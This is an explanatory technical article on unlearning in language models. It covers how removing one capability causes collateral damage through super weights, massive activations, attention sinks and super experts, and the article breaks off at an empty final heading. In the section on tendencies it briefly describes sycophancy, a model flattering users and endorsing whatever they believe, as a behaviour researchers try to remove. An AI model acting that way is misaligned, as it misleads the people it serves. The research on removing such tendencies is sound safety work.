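# Removing a capability from a language model when it shares components with everything else

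## What it means to remove a capability from a model

Removing a capability from a language model means changing the trained model so that it can no longer do one particular thing, such as answer detailed questions about virology, but can still do everything else. Researchers usually call this unlearning. Developers want it because privacy law gives people a right to have their data deleted, publishers dispute the use of their texts, and some knowledge is dangerous if misused. Preserving everything else is hard because a model doesn't store virology separately, so removing it may also remove some immunology or, in bad cases, the ability to write a sentence. This loss of other capabilities is called collateral damage.

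*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, it predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, by giving every token in the vocabulary a probability. After "So long and thanks for", the model in the book's example gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, the model picks a token, appends it and predicts again. Training improves these predictions by adjusting the model's parameters, numbers that are mostly weights. A large model has billions of parameters, and unlearning changes some of them.

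### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design. For each token, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, a list of up to tens of thousands of numbers that each layer updates. Each position in the list is called a channel. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the means by which all layers pass information to each other. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, and whatever it adds stays there until a later layer cancels it.

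A layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads working side by side, and each head compares the current token with the earlier ones, gives each a weight, and copies information from the heavily weighted tokens into the current token's stream. The feed-forward block works on one token at a time. In the widely copied Llama design, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, set out part by part, it has three matrices. The gate matrix and the up matrix each turn the incoming vector h into a vector three or four times as long. A smooth function called SiLU then flattens the negative gate values to near zero and lets large positive ones through, the block multiplies the two long vectors entry by entry, and the down matrix brings the product back to the width of the stream:

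output = Down · [ SiLU(Gate · h) × (Up · h) ]

The entries of the long vector in the middle are the block's neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains the arrangement as a kind of memory. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the incoming vector and adds a fixed vector, its column of the down matrix, scaled by the strength of its response. So a single neuron can alter every channel.

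Before each block, the model normalizes the vector by rescaling it to a standard length. The common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its length and multiplies it by the square root of the number of channels. If four channels hold 1, 1, 1 and 1, nothing changes. If they hold 100, 1, 1 and 1, the result is about 2, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02. One extreme channel shrinks all the others, so deleting the component that produces the extreme value makes the other three roughly fifty times larger in the input to the next block.

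Mixture-of-experts models replace the single feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) examines, has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and uses eight per token, so only 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters are active at a time. Other designs add a shared expert that every token passes through. The models in *ParGLU* (2026), for example, have 20 routed experts and one shared expert per layer. The shared expert is shared by design, while sharing elsewhere in a transformer arises during training without being planned.

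There is good reason to expect capabilities to overlap heavily in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that one feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has channels, so by the middle of a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many neurons as channels have written to the stream. The neurons can't each have their own channel, so information lies along directions, meaning fixed proportions across many channels, and the directions for different topics are not guaranteed to be separate.

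### Facts, capabilities and tendencies

The simplest target for removal is a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Even then, it is unclear what else should be removed with it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a model that has forgotten this fact should also stop stating that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France.

A capability is the ability to do a whole class of tasks, and no list of sentences covers all of it. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who must remove the effect of mathematical solutions that it used without permission. After the removal, the model fails on the questions in that collection but still solves hard problems of other kinds, using a skill that the collection may have helped to build. The removal would still pass a test limited to the original questions. The same worry applies to WMDP, a widely used set of multiple-choice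 questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A low score shows that the model gets these questions wrong, but not that it would be unable to help with hazardous work in these fields.

A tendency is what a model does by default. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) try to remove sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and endorsing whatever they believe. The model must still understand flattery and answer people who state opinions. For tendencies, they therefore pair each bad example with a harmless one that has the same prompt or surrounding context, so that the two differ in little besides the behaviour. Removing sycophancy probably puts much more at risk than removing virology knowledge, because sycophancy is likely to overlap with ordinary conversation, while virology is likely to overlap with biology.

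### Four ways to remove something

The bluntest method sets neurons' activations to zero while the model runs. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) define this as choosing a set of neurons, replacing each one's activation with 0, and leaving the rest as they were. This removes the chosen neurons' contribution for every input, including those unrelated to the target capability.

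Pruning sets individual weights to zero, so it is finer-grained than zeroing a neuron. Zeroing a neuron removes the contribution of its whole column of the down matrix, while pruning can zero a single entry in that column and remove only the neuron's effect on one channel.

Direct editing computes a specific change to the weights. PISCES, a method covered in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break activations into more interpretable features. It finds the features that belong to a concept and edits the matching directions in the feed-forward weights. PISCES can miss anything the autoencoder failed to capture, and it doesn't edit the attention weights. Other editing methods overwrite one association with another. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists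 damage to unrelated abilities among the risks of unlearning this way.

Most work takes the remaining route, further training. The developer collects a forget set, examples of what should go, and a retain set, examples of what should stay, and then trains the model to lower a sum of this form:

total = a × (forget loss) + b × (retain loss) + c × (distance from the original weights)

The weights a, b and c set the balance between the terms, and many methods omit the last term. Methods differ mainly in the forget loss. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, making the forget examples less probable at each step, and can ruin general text generation if unrestrained. Negative preference optimization (NPO) also makes the forget examples less probable, but it pushes less on an example as the model's probability for it falls. Representation misdirection (RMU) steers the model's internal activations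 on forget text towards a fixed random vector and keeps its activations on retain text near their original values.

"Unlearning" had a stricter meaning before it was applied to language models. Yoon and colleagues want to restore that meaning, in which the goal is to take an exact list of training documents and produce a model indistinguishable from one retrained without them. Nobody has such a list for virology, so *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) uses one set of data to demonstrate undesired capabilities and another to demonstrate desired ones, without claiming that the two sets divide up the training data. Safety work usually uses this looser sense. Under the strict sense, though, some loss near the target may be correct, because a model that had never seen any virology would presumably know less immunology too.

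The looser definition also depends heavily on the retain set. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the task is lopsided, because the forget target is narrow while the model must keep every fact outside it, and no dataset can list all of those facts. The retain loss protects what the retain set samples, and the developer relies on generalization for the rest.

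Filtering a model's outputs or training it to refuse is different from removing a capability. A filter leaves the weights unchanged, and refusal training changes which questions the model answers more than it changes the knowledge stored in its weights. Other weight changes can also suppress knowledge without removing it, since brief further training often restores it.

### Measuring collateral damage

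Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Lower is better, and there is no upper limit. It is calculated by averaging the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that really came next, reversing the sign, and taking the exponential. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the text continues "all the", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and then "the" 0.77. The logarithms are −0.82 and −0.26, which average −0.54, so the perplexity is e^0.54, or about 1.7. If a damaged model gave each word 0.01, the perplexity would be 100, the same as for blind guessing among 100 equally likely words. Qin and colleagues report damage as the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of perplexity after removal to perplexity before, and they count a set of neurons as critical if removing it multiplies perplexity by at least ten.

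Perplexity depends only on the probability of the token that occurred. KL divergence compares the probabilities of all possible tokens before and after the change. For each token, the old probability is multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of old to new, and the results are added up. If the model in the example swapped its probabilities for "all" and "the" and left the others alone, the KL divergence would be 0.03. If the text continued with "your", still at 0.15, perplexity at that token would not change. Sondej and colleagues stop each unlearning method once the KL divergence on 128 held-out Wikipedia passages exceeds 0.01, a third of the value in the example, and then compare how much each method has made the model forget.

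Benchmark accuracy, the share of test questions a model answers correctly, is closest to what users care about, but it can diverge widely from perplexity. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) pruned OLMo-7B's super weights, single parameters on which the whole model seems to depend. Perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option school science questions, fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, where guessing would give about 25%. The model only has to rank the right option above three others, which it may still manage when it can no longer write. An unlearning paper that reports only multiple-choice scores could therefore miss serious damage to the model.

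Small benchmarks are also noisy. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), adding a new component to an unlearning method lowered the score on HumanEval, a programming test, by 3.7 percentage points. The test has 164 problems, so the drop is six problems, or about two thirds of a standard error.

The damage measured also depends on which subjects are tested. *PreUnlearn* (2026) separates the intended loss from damage in the same domain and damage in unrelated domains. On a broad exam such as MMLU, which covers dozens of subjects, a model's average score can barely change even when its microbiology score collapses.

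### Two explanations of the damage

One explanation for why removing one capability harms others is that every task depends on a few high-magnitude units. These are weights, neurons and channels that carry or produce extreme values, including the super weights just mentioned and massive activations, which are enormous values in a few channels at a few tokens. A removal that disturbs any of them disturbs every task, whatever capability it targeted. Qin and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter model by asking for the capital of France. The model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 with one critical neuron set to zero, 0.46 with two, and 0.000005 with three.

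The other explanation is broad sharing. The target overlaps with other abilities along many ordinary directions, rather than in a single special unit, so changing the target also changes them. In one middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Sondej and colleagues found the 50 directions along which activations on hazardous biology text vary most. These directions also accounted for 36.4% of the variation on harmless text from the same field. When they translated high-variance directions into vocabulary, they got words like "virus" and "RNA", but also "the" and "in". *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise attributes the harm done to neighbouring benign tasks to unconstrained updates that alter shared representations.

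If the damage comes from changing high-magnitude units, it should appear suddenly, affect grammar and arithmetic as much as biology, and mostly disappear when the developer repeats the removal with those units left alone. If it comes from broad sharing of components, it should grow with the size of the change and be worse for subjects closer to the target, so immunology should suffer more than French. In that case, sparing a handful of units should help very little.

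The two explanations also call for different repairs. A developer who believes the first needs a reliable list of the units and a way to keep the edit from changing them, or a model trained not to develop them. Size alone is not enough to identify these units, since Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the largest weights in five other models and saw no measurable effect. If sharing is broad, there are no particular units to list. The developer has to confine the change to directions that the target capability uses and little else does, or train the model from the start so that the target is separate. Where the target and other capabilities rely on the same knowledge, the developer has to accept some loss.

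A model could have both broadly shared directions and a few high-magnitude units, and measurements can confuse the two. A channel with enormous activations at a few tokens and ordinary ones elsewhere has high variance, so it may appear among the top directions of an analysis meant to find broad sharing. The cleanest test is to remove the target while holding the high-magnitude units fixed, then measure how much of the damage remains.

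## Finding the high-magnitude units and what produces them

Researchers have described five kinds of extreme value in language models, and papers often use one name where another would be more accurate. Super weights and super experts consist of parameters, so a developer can exclude them from an edit. The other three are patterns in the values a model computes as it runs. Many weights contribute to these patterns, so edits in many places can disturb them.

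| Name | What it is | Where it usually sits |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier feature | A channel with far larger values than other channels at many tokens | The same few channels of the residual stream, whatever the text |
| Massive activation | An extreme value in a few channels at a few tokens, nearly constant whatever the input | The first token and some punctuation, from an early layer to a late one |
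| Attention sink | A token that receives much of the attention regardless of its meaning | Usually the first token, in many heads |
| Super weight | A single parameter whose removal raises perplexity by orders of magnitude | The down matrix of a feed-forward block, typically an early one |
| Super expert | An expert whose output creates massive activations | A handful of experts in the early layers of a mixture-of-experts model |

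### Detecting each kind

One forward pass, meaning one run of the model over some text without any training, is enough to find candidates for all five.

To find outlier features, the developer records the size of every channel at every token and looks for channels that stay large throughout. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the observation of such channels to 2021, when Timkey and van Schijndel reported a few with extremely large values in GPT-2. In 2022 Dettmers and colleagues documented them in much larger models, where they mattered for quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. Massive activations show up in the same recording, but only at a few tokens. The developer can tell the two apart by taking each channel's median over tokens, because two extreme tokens in a text of 500 hardly move the median, though they can dominate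 the average.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, test for massive activations in each feed-forward block's output at the first token. They flag the block if its largest channel exceeds both 100 and ten times the median channel. In Llama 3.2 1B, the largest value is about 400. Sun and colleagues report that massive activations occur in the same few channels, which spike together in nearly fixed proportions. In Llama 3 8B, these are channels 788, 1384 and 4062.

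Attention sinks are visible in the attention weights. Sun and colleagues take 64-token passages and average, over all positions, the attention a head gives to each token. They count a head as having a sink if some token in the first half of the passage averages more than 0.3, and call the share of such heads the sink ratio. The threshold is roughly four times the average of about 0.07 that the first token would get from a head that spread its attention evenly over the available tokens.

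*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes a different test. A token counts as a sink if the total attention it receives is more than some multiple of the average token's total, and that multiple can be as high as 1,000. The attention each token gives out sums to 1, so the average total is always 1, and a token in a passage of L tokens can receive at most L. With the multiple set at 1,000, no passage of 1,000 tokens or fewer can contain a sink. Counts of sinks from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the tests and passage lengths match.

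Finding a super weight requires measuring the input and output of the down matrix, in which each entry connects one neuron to one channel. The entry that connects a neuron with an extreme value to a channel with an extreme output is the candidate. In 2024, Yu and colleagues identified super weights from these activation spikes using a single forward pass. Subramanian and colleagues later ran 1,000 passages through OLMo-1B and found nine positions that produced the largest spikes every time. The next most consistent position did so in 63% of passages. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for this model, so a weight that consistently produces spikes may not be critical. Size is a worse guide. Zeroing the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B did no measurable harm, although they reach 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B.

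*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li et al., 2025) identifies super experts by the largest value that each expert's down matrix produces. An expert counts as a super expert if this value is in the top 0.5% for the model, exceeds a tenth of the model's maximum, and comes from a layer where massive activations form. The layer condition excludes some experts near the end of the network that produce extreme values without creating massive activations.

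In Qwen3-30B-A3B, three of 6,144 experts qualify, with values of 744, 540 and 430. The fourth-highest value is 63.5, below the cutoff of 74.4. Mixtral 8x7B has one super expert among 256. DeepSeek-R1 has ten among 15,677, but the division is less clean, since the lowest of the ten values is 67.0, just above the cutoff of 61.6. In the Qwen, Mixtral and smaller DeepSeek models that Su and colleagues compared, the same experts qualified before and after post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. A list made for the base model should therefore still be valid for the assistant.

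### From spike to sink

Sun and colleagues traced how a massive activation arises and leads to an attention sink in Llama and Qwen models. The activation starts in an early feed-forward block, which in Llama 2 7B is in the second of 32 layers. The first token's vector has an ordinary size until this block adds huge values to a few of its channels.

The first token has nothing before it, so all of its attention goes to itself. The early attention blocks therefore apply the same linear map to it in every prompt, and this map turns its vector towards a direction that makes the feed-forward block produce a spike. The token's identity hardly matters, since 99.65% of Llama 2 7B's vocabulary produces a spike in first position. The exceptions are mostly rare characters whose embeddings barely changed during training. Periods and newlines can spike later in a text because they too attend mostly to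 themselves in the early layers.

The residual stream then carries the spike forward almost unchanged, because the middle blocks' additions to the spike channels are typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the spike.

Normalization before each attention block turns the spike into a nearly constant vector. Llama 2 7B has 4,096 channels, so after normalization no channel can exceed √4096, or 64. If two channels held 2,000 and 1,000 and all the others about 1, normalization would turn these values into about 57, 29 and 0.03. Since the spike channels keep nearly the same proportions at every spike token, the normalized vectors for a period and an opening "The" are almost identical, although their ordinary channels differ. Sun and colleagues compare the result to an extra parameter of the model, because it hardly depends on the input.

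Some attention heads use this vector as a sink. A head scores an earlier token by comparing the current token's query vector with the earlier token's key vector, and computes keys from the normalized stream. The spike token's key therefore depends on only a few rows of the key matrix and barely changes between prompts. In sink heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to ordinary keys, so the spike token gets most of the attention on almost any text. No sink forms in heads whose queries lie closer to the ordinary keys.

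One or more late blocks write values of the same size and opposite sign, which cancel the spike before the model makes its prediction. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward block of layer 31 does this. The spike may not stay cancelled in every model, because Shi and colleagues saw the first token spike again in the last two layers and have no explanation for it.

### How a feed-forward block amplifies its input

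The formula for a feed-forward block shows how a moderate input can produce an output in the thousands. Let h be the normalized input with d channels, so that its length is √d. Let gᵢ and uᵢ be the rows of the gate and up matrices that feed neuron i, and let Dₖᵢ be the entry of the down matrix that connects neuron i to channel k. Sun and colleagues observed that SiLU leaves the gate values of spike tokens in Llama 2 7B nearly unchanged. Without SiLU, neuron i has the value (gᵢ·h)(uᵢ·h), and the output in channel k is

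outputₖ ≈ Σᵢ Dₖᵢ (gᵢ·h)(uᵢ·h) = hᵀ Sₖ h

where Sₖ is a symmetric matrix that depends only on the weights. Every symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions sⱼ of length 1, its eigenvectors, each with a strength λⱼ, its eigenvalue. In these terms,

outputₖ ≈ Σⱼ λⱼ (sⱼ·h)²

For spike channels, one λ is far larger than the others, so the remaining terms can go. If θ is the angle between its direction s and the input h, then s·h = √d · cos θ, and

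outputₖ ≈ λ (s·h)² = λ · d · cos²θ

Sun and colleagues print the last expression as λ · √d · cos θ, which must be a slip, because their previous line contains the square. With d = 4,096 and cos θ = 0.5, the correct expression, λ · d · cos²θ, gives 1,024λ, while the printed one gives 32λ. The slip doesn't affect their argument, which uses the squared form. The square also helps to explain why so few tokens spike. An input with a cosine of 0.5 gets 25 times the output of one with a cosine of 0.1, whereas without the square it would get five times.

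In Llama 2 7B, all the spike channels have almost the same direction s, so they spike together, in proportions set by their values of λ.

Super weights fit the same formula. If a single neuron dominates and its gate and up rows are parallel, λ equals Dₖᵢ times the lengths of the two rows, so an extremely large Dₖᵢ produces an extremely large λ. Sun and colleagues found that the spike channels have abnormally large entries in the down matrix and nearly parallel gate and up rows.

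Gated feed-forward blocks make spikes grow quickly, but spikes can form without them. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and found that the largest activation was 3,818 with the standard feed-forward block, 688 with a single linear layer in its place, and 637 with attention blocks only. The latter two models built up their spikes gradually over several layers.

### One layer or one channel?

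Shi and colleagues also trace the spike to an early feed-forward block, but they place its origin in a single layer and attribute it partly to the normalization just before the block. RMSNorm rescales the vector, then multiplies each channel by a learned scale. In layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, the first token's values are concentrated in the channels with the largest scales, so the token comes out much larger than the others. When Shi and colleagues removed this normalization, the spike became much smaller but remained. When they removed the feed-forward block instead, a spike still appeared in the middle layers and then faded.

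The single-layer account does not easily explain that last result, because a spike appeared without the block that was supposed to generate it. In some models, more than one layer also contributes to the spike. Sun and colleagues found two blocks that write it in Qwen2.5 7B, and the three super experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B sit in three successive layers, each of which makes it larger. The normalization finding is easier to reconcile with Sun and colleagues' derivation. They fold the learned scales into the gate and up matrices, which leaves the output unchanged, so λ already includes the effect Shi and colleagues measured.

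Reports also differ on which layer is decisive. Shi and colleagues put it at layer 6 in Llama 3.1 8B, while Mao and colleagues put it at the second layer in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek fine-tuned from the same model. Different ways of counting layers can't explain a gap that large, so developers would do better to run the test on their own model than to rely on a published table.

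Mao and colleagues narrow the trigger down to one channel of the block's input, which is channel 894 in Llama 3.2 1B. For the first token of one random sequence, this channel held 8.8, while every other channel stayed below 2 in absolute value. At the other four tokens, channel 894 held values between −0.8 and 1.0. When they fed the block random vectors with the largest value swapped into channel 894, the output showed massive activations. Putting the same value into channel 0 or channel 1742 did not produce them. The researchers found a trigger channel in all six models they tested, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, though its position differs between models. In three of the six, the value has to be strongly negative.

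Mao and colleagues also report that the explanation Sun and colleagues gave in March 2026 holds for only a few models, because it assumes that SiLU leaves the gate values nearly unchanged. They compared the gate values of first tokens before and after SiLU, using cosine similarity and the ratio of lengths. Both would be 1 if SiLU changed nothing.

| Model | Cosine similarity | Ratio of lengths |
|---|---|---|
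| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Only Llama 2 7B comes close, by their reading, and this is the model for which Sun and colleagues had demonstrated the assumption.

Most of the earlier derivation still holds, however. If the trigger channel has a large value x, the gate and up values of each neuron are both roughly proportional to x. The output therefore still grows with x², but only neurons with positive gate values contribute, because SiLU shuts off the rest. SiLU can change the gate vector greatly by shutting off many neurons while barely affecting the few that produce the spike. In Llama 3.2 1B, one neuron accounts for nearly all of the effect. Including SiLU also explains why the trigger has a fixed sign. The purely quadratic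 formula gives the same output for h and −h, but in a real block, reversing h makes the positive gate values negative, so SiLU shuts off the neurons that produced the spike.

The evidence that this one channel controls the sink is weaker. Mao and colleagues overwrote channel 894 at the first token of ten ordinary sentences and measured the average share of attention that token received in the next layer. The share was originally 0.89 and stayed there for every value down to −2.5, including the values ordinary tokens have. It fell to 0.46 only at −7.5 and below. If a high value in this channel were necessary, setting it to 1 should have weakened the sink. Something else about the first token must either help trigger the spike or attract attention without it.

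### Whether sinks depend on spikes

Sun and colleagues trained models from scratch and found that attention sinks and massive activations can each occur without the other, although Shi and colleagues regard the sinks as a consequence of the activations. In one model, a different arrangement of normalization cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 92, while the sink ratio fell only from 46.0% to 42.0%. In another, computing the training loss only at positions beyond the first 1,024 tokens lowered the sink ratio to 13.0% and raised the largest activation to 38,470. Perplexity was about 10 in all three models.

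Models that have already learned to use spikes may still depend on them. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports the effect of holding the three most extreme channels at zero or at their median throughout the network in Llama, GPT-2 and Pythia. In Llama, attention to the first token fell from 0.675 to 0.049. GPT-2 and Pythia, which use LayerNorm, an older form of normalization, produce their sinks in some other way. The test covered only eight sequences, but the effect in Llama was very large.

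These results are compatible. A model can learn to form sinks without spikes if its design discourages spikes from the start, but a trained model that uses spikes to form sinks has no chance to learn another way when an edit removes them. Unlearning starts from a trained model, so the spike channels in models like Llama probably need protection, even though a model with a different design could work without them.

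*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) offers a training-based explanation for the spikes at sink tokens. During training, error signals called gradients pass backwards through the network and determine how each weight changes. When many later tokens attend to the first token, their gradients accumulate there. Normalization shrinks the gradient passing through it in proportion to the size of the vector, so a huge activation reduces the gradient that reaches the first token. The paper tests this explanation by adding a component that weakens gradients on the path through the sink's value vector, the information that other tokens copy from it. Massive activations became much smaller and attention sinks remained, as the explanation predicts.

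*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a related result for Pythia-410M, where adding a gate to attention reduced the concentration of attention, the build-up of gradients and the massive activations. This is weaker support because all three fell together. On the gradient account, the sink creates the pressure that makes the spike grow during training, and the trained model then uses the spike to produce the sink in each forward pass.

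Gradient pressure doesn't explain why the extreme values fall in single channels instead of spreading along a direction across many. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports evidence from training dynamics for an earlier proposal that the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, causes this.

### What a sink does for a head

The usual explanation for sinks begins with softmax, the function that turns a head's scores into attention weights. Softmax makes the weights add up to 1, so a head must put its attention somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. It can put that attention on a sink, and if the sink's value vector is very short, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

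Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to a sink whose value vector is 0.05 times the ordinary length, and 10% to other tokens with value vectors of ordinary length. Its output is at most 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145 times the ordinary length. If the sink's value vector also had ordinary length, the output could be close to that length.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) discusses a head in Llama 2 7B that behaves this way. It attends to various tokens on code but almost entirely to the first token on Wikipedia text. The paper also constructs a task in which a head must act when a trigger appears and otherwise do nothing, and proves that softmax attention needs a sink to solve it. ReLU attention can solve the task without a sink because it can set all the weights to zero.

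Sun and colleagues add that sinks help heads concentrate on nearby text. A head can put its spare attention on the first token instead of on distant words, which fits the drop in sinks when the researchers trained only on late positions. The sink ratio fell to 6.4% when they gave each head an explicit gate that depended on the current input, apparently because the gate could switch a head off without a sink.

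Some sinks do contribute to the output, however. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes heads that use a sink to do nothing from heads that use it to broadcast, adding the same vector to many tokens. Attention weights look the same in both cases, so Fesser and colleagues measure the length of the sink's value vector and check whether the updates to different tokens all point the same way. They found both types in a large vision transformer. Sinks in early and middle layers often had value vectors less than 0.2 times the usual length, while many in deeper layers had value vectors of ordinary length and broadcast a shared update.

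Vision transformers let every image patch attend to every other, so the proportions may be different in language models. But *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes language-model sinks with large value vectors that strongly influence a head's output. The "do nothing" explanation therefore applies to many sinks, but not all.

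Either kind could cause a narrow edit to do broad damage. Fesser and colleagues found that setting the value vector of a do-nothing sink to zero made little difference, but replacing it with an ordinary value vector, or blocking attention to the sink, disrupted the model's representations. If the same holds in language models, an edit aimed at virology could do harm without deleting anything, by giving the first token a normal-sized value vector. Heads that should add nothing would then add unwanted content to every token, whatever the subject of the text.

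## Whether deleting or changing these units damages everything at once

In many language models, deleting a few high-magnitude units leaves the model unable to write a sentence. In 2021, Kovaleva and colleagues hurt the performance of BERT, an early transformer, by disabling outlier weights. In 2022, Dettmers and colleagues designed the 8-bit quantization method LLM.int8() around the need to keep outlier features precise. In 2024, Yu and colleagues caused a collapse by zeroing one "super weight". Recent studies cover many more models and have found exceptions. Far fewer experiments address whether unlearning does its damage this way.

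### Masking a few neurons

Qin and colleagues carried out the broadest deletion study, on 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek-R1, Phi and Qwen families. They took a 30-token passage from Wikipedia, added random noise to its embeddings 100 times, and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed on average. They then masked the top-ranked neuron, then the top two, and so on, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. In every model, this took between 3 and 45 neurons.

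The severity of the damage varied enormously between models. Masking three neurons in Qwen2.5-72B raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.23 to about 22,400. Masking three in Gemma-7B raised it from 9.98 to 6 × 10²¹. (The paper's abstract attributes this rise of 20 orders of magnitude to the 72B model, but the results show it in Gemma-7B.) Damaging Qwen2.5-32B required masking 45 neurons, and its perplexity rose only from 7.40 to 101.

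After masking, three models with 70 or 72 billion parameters scored exactly zero on all seven benchmarks. One of the benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond, is a set of four-option science questions on which guessing would score about 25%, so these models had presumably stopped giving readable answers at all.

The collapse has a sharp threshold. Llama 3.2 1B has four critical neurons and a normal perplexity of 17.9. Masking any one of them raised perplexity to between 18.1 and 18.5, masking any two raised it to at most 19.7, and masking any three raised it to at most 24.9. Masking all four raised it to 1.6 million. In the 3B model, masking the worst set of three roughly doubled perplexity, from 13.5 to 30.2, and masking all four raised it to 387,000. Testing these neurons one at a time would therefore fail to show that they matter.

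Most of the critical neurons are in the down matrices of the first and last few layers. They appear to be outputs of those matrices, so masking one stops a feed-forward block from writing to one channel of the residual stream. Early blocks write massive activations to the residual stream and late blocks cancel them, so many of the critical neurons may be where this happens. This might also explain the threshold, because as long as one spike channel remains, it still dominates the first token's vector after normalization.

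Qin and colleagues argue that their neurons are not merely scale outliers, because the model collapses in the same way in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. That test rules out rounding and overflow errors, but it doesn't show that the neurons have ordinary values, since an extreme value would also behave the same way at all three precisions. Stronger evidence against the link to spikes is that masking as many as 1,000 neurons ranked by activation size instead did much less damage in three large models.

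Ranking by activation size worked well in another study. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) tested two models that answer questions about images. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, they ranked neurons by activation size alone, and masking five in the language part caused collapse for all ten kinds of object they tried. In InstructBLIP, they ranked neurons by activation multiplied by gradient, and collapse required masking between 1,200 and 10,600. InstructBLIP may be sturdier, but Qin and colleagues found that ranking by gradients misses critical neurons, so it may instead have a small critical set that the ranking didn't put at the top. Searches of this kind give only an upper limit on the smallest number of neurons whose masking causes collapse.

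### Removing whole experts

In mixture-of-experts models, the equivalent experiment is to skip certain experts whenever the router picks them. Su and colleagues did this with the super experts, the few whose outputs create massive activations. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, accuracy on ARC-Easy, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that require the model to write out a solution.

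| Model | Experts removed | Perplexity | ARC-Easy | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 8.70 → 59.86 | 79.5% → 76.1% | 89.6% → 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 6.31 → 10.75 | 78.4% → 54.9% | 37.8% → 9.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 of 256 | 3.84 → 6.23 | 84.3% → 64.4% | 57.3% → 24.3% |

When Su and colleagues removed as many random experts as there were super experts, hardly anything changed, even when the random experts came from the same layers. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, perplexity stayed at 8.70 in that control and average accuracy changed by 0.01 percentage points. Removing the super experts also eliminated the model's massive activations and about 90% of the attention that normally goes to the first token.

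Removing the ten super experts from DeepSeek-R1, which writes long chains of reasoning before it answers, raised its perplexity only from 3.33 to 5.18. But its score on a set of 500 competition maths problems fell from 97.6% to 4.0%, and its scores on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, fell to zero. Qwen3-30B-A3B failed in the same way in thinking mode, repeating itself in nearly every answer to the maths problems until it reached its output limit.

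Perplexity can miss this kind of failure because the model gets the true preceding text at every token, while in a long answer it has to build on its own output. If each token carried a 0.1% risk of falling into a loop, the model would finish a 20-token answer without looping 98% of the time, but a 5,000-token solution less than 1% of the time. OLMo-7B without its super weights showed the opposite mismatch.

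These results complicate one sign that should distinguish damage to high-magnitude units from damage through broad sharing. If every capability depends on the units, damaging them should lower arithmetic scores as much as biology scores, yet Qwen3-30B-A3B lost half its arithmetic score and almost none of its school science score. However, the two tests also differ in format, which probably matters more than subject. A fair check would compare subjects within one format, such as multiple-choice biology and multiple-choice history.

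### Zeroing the spikes themselves

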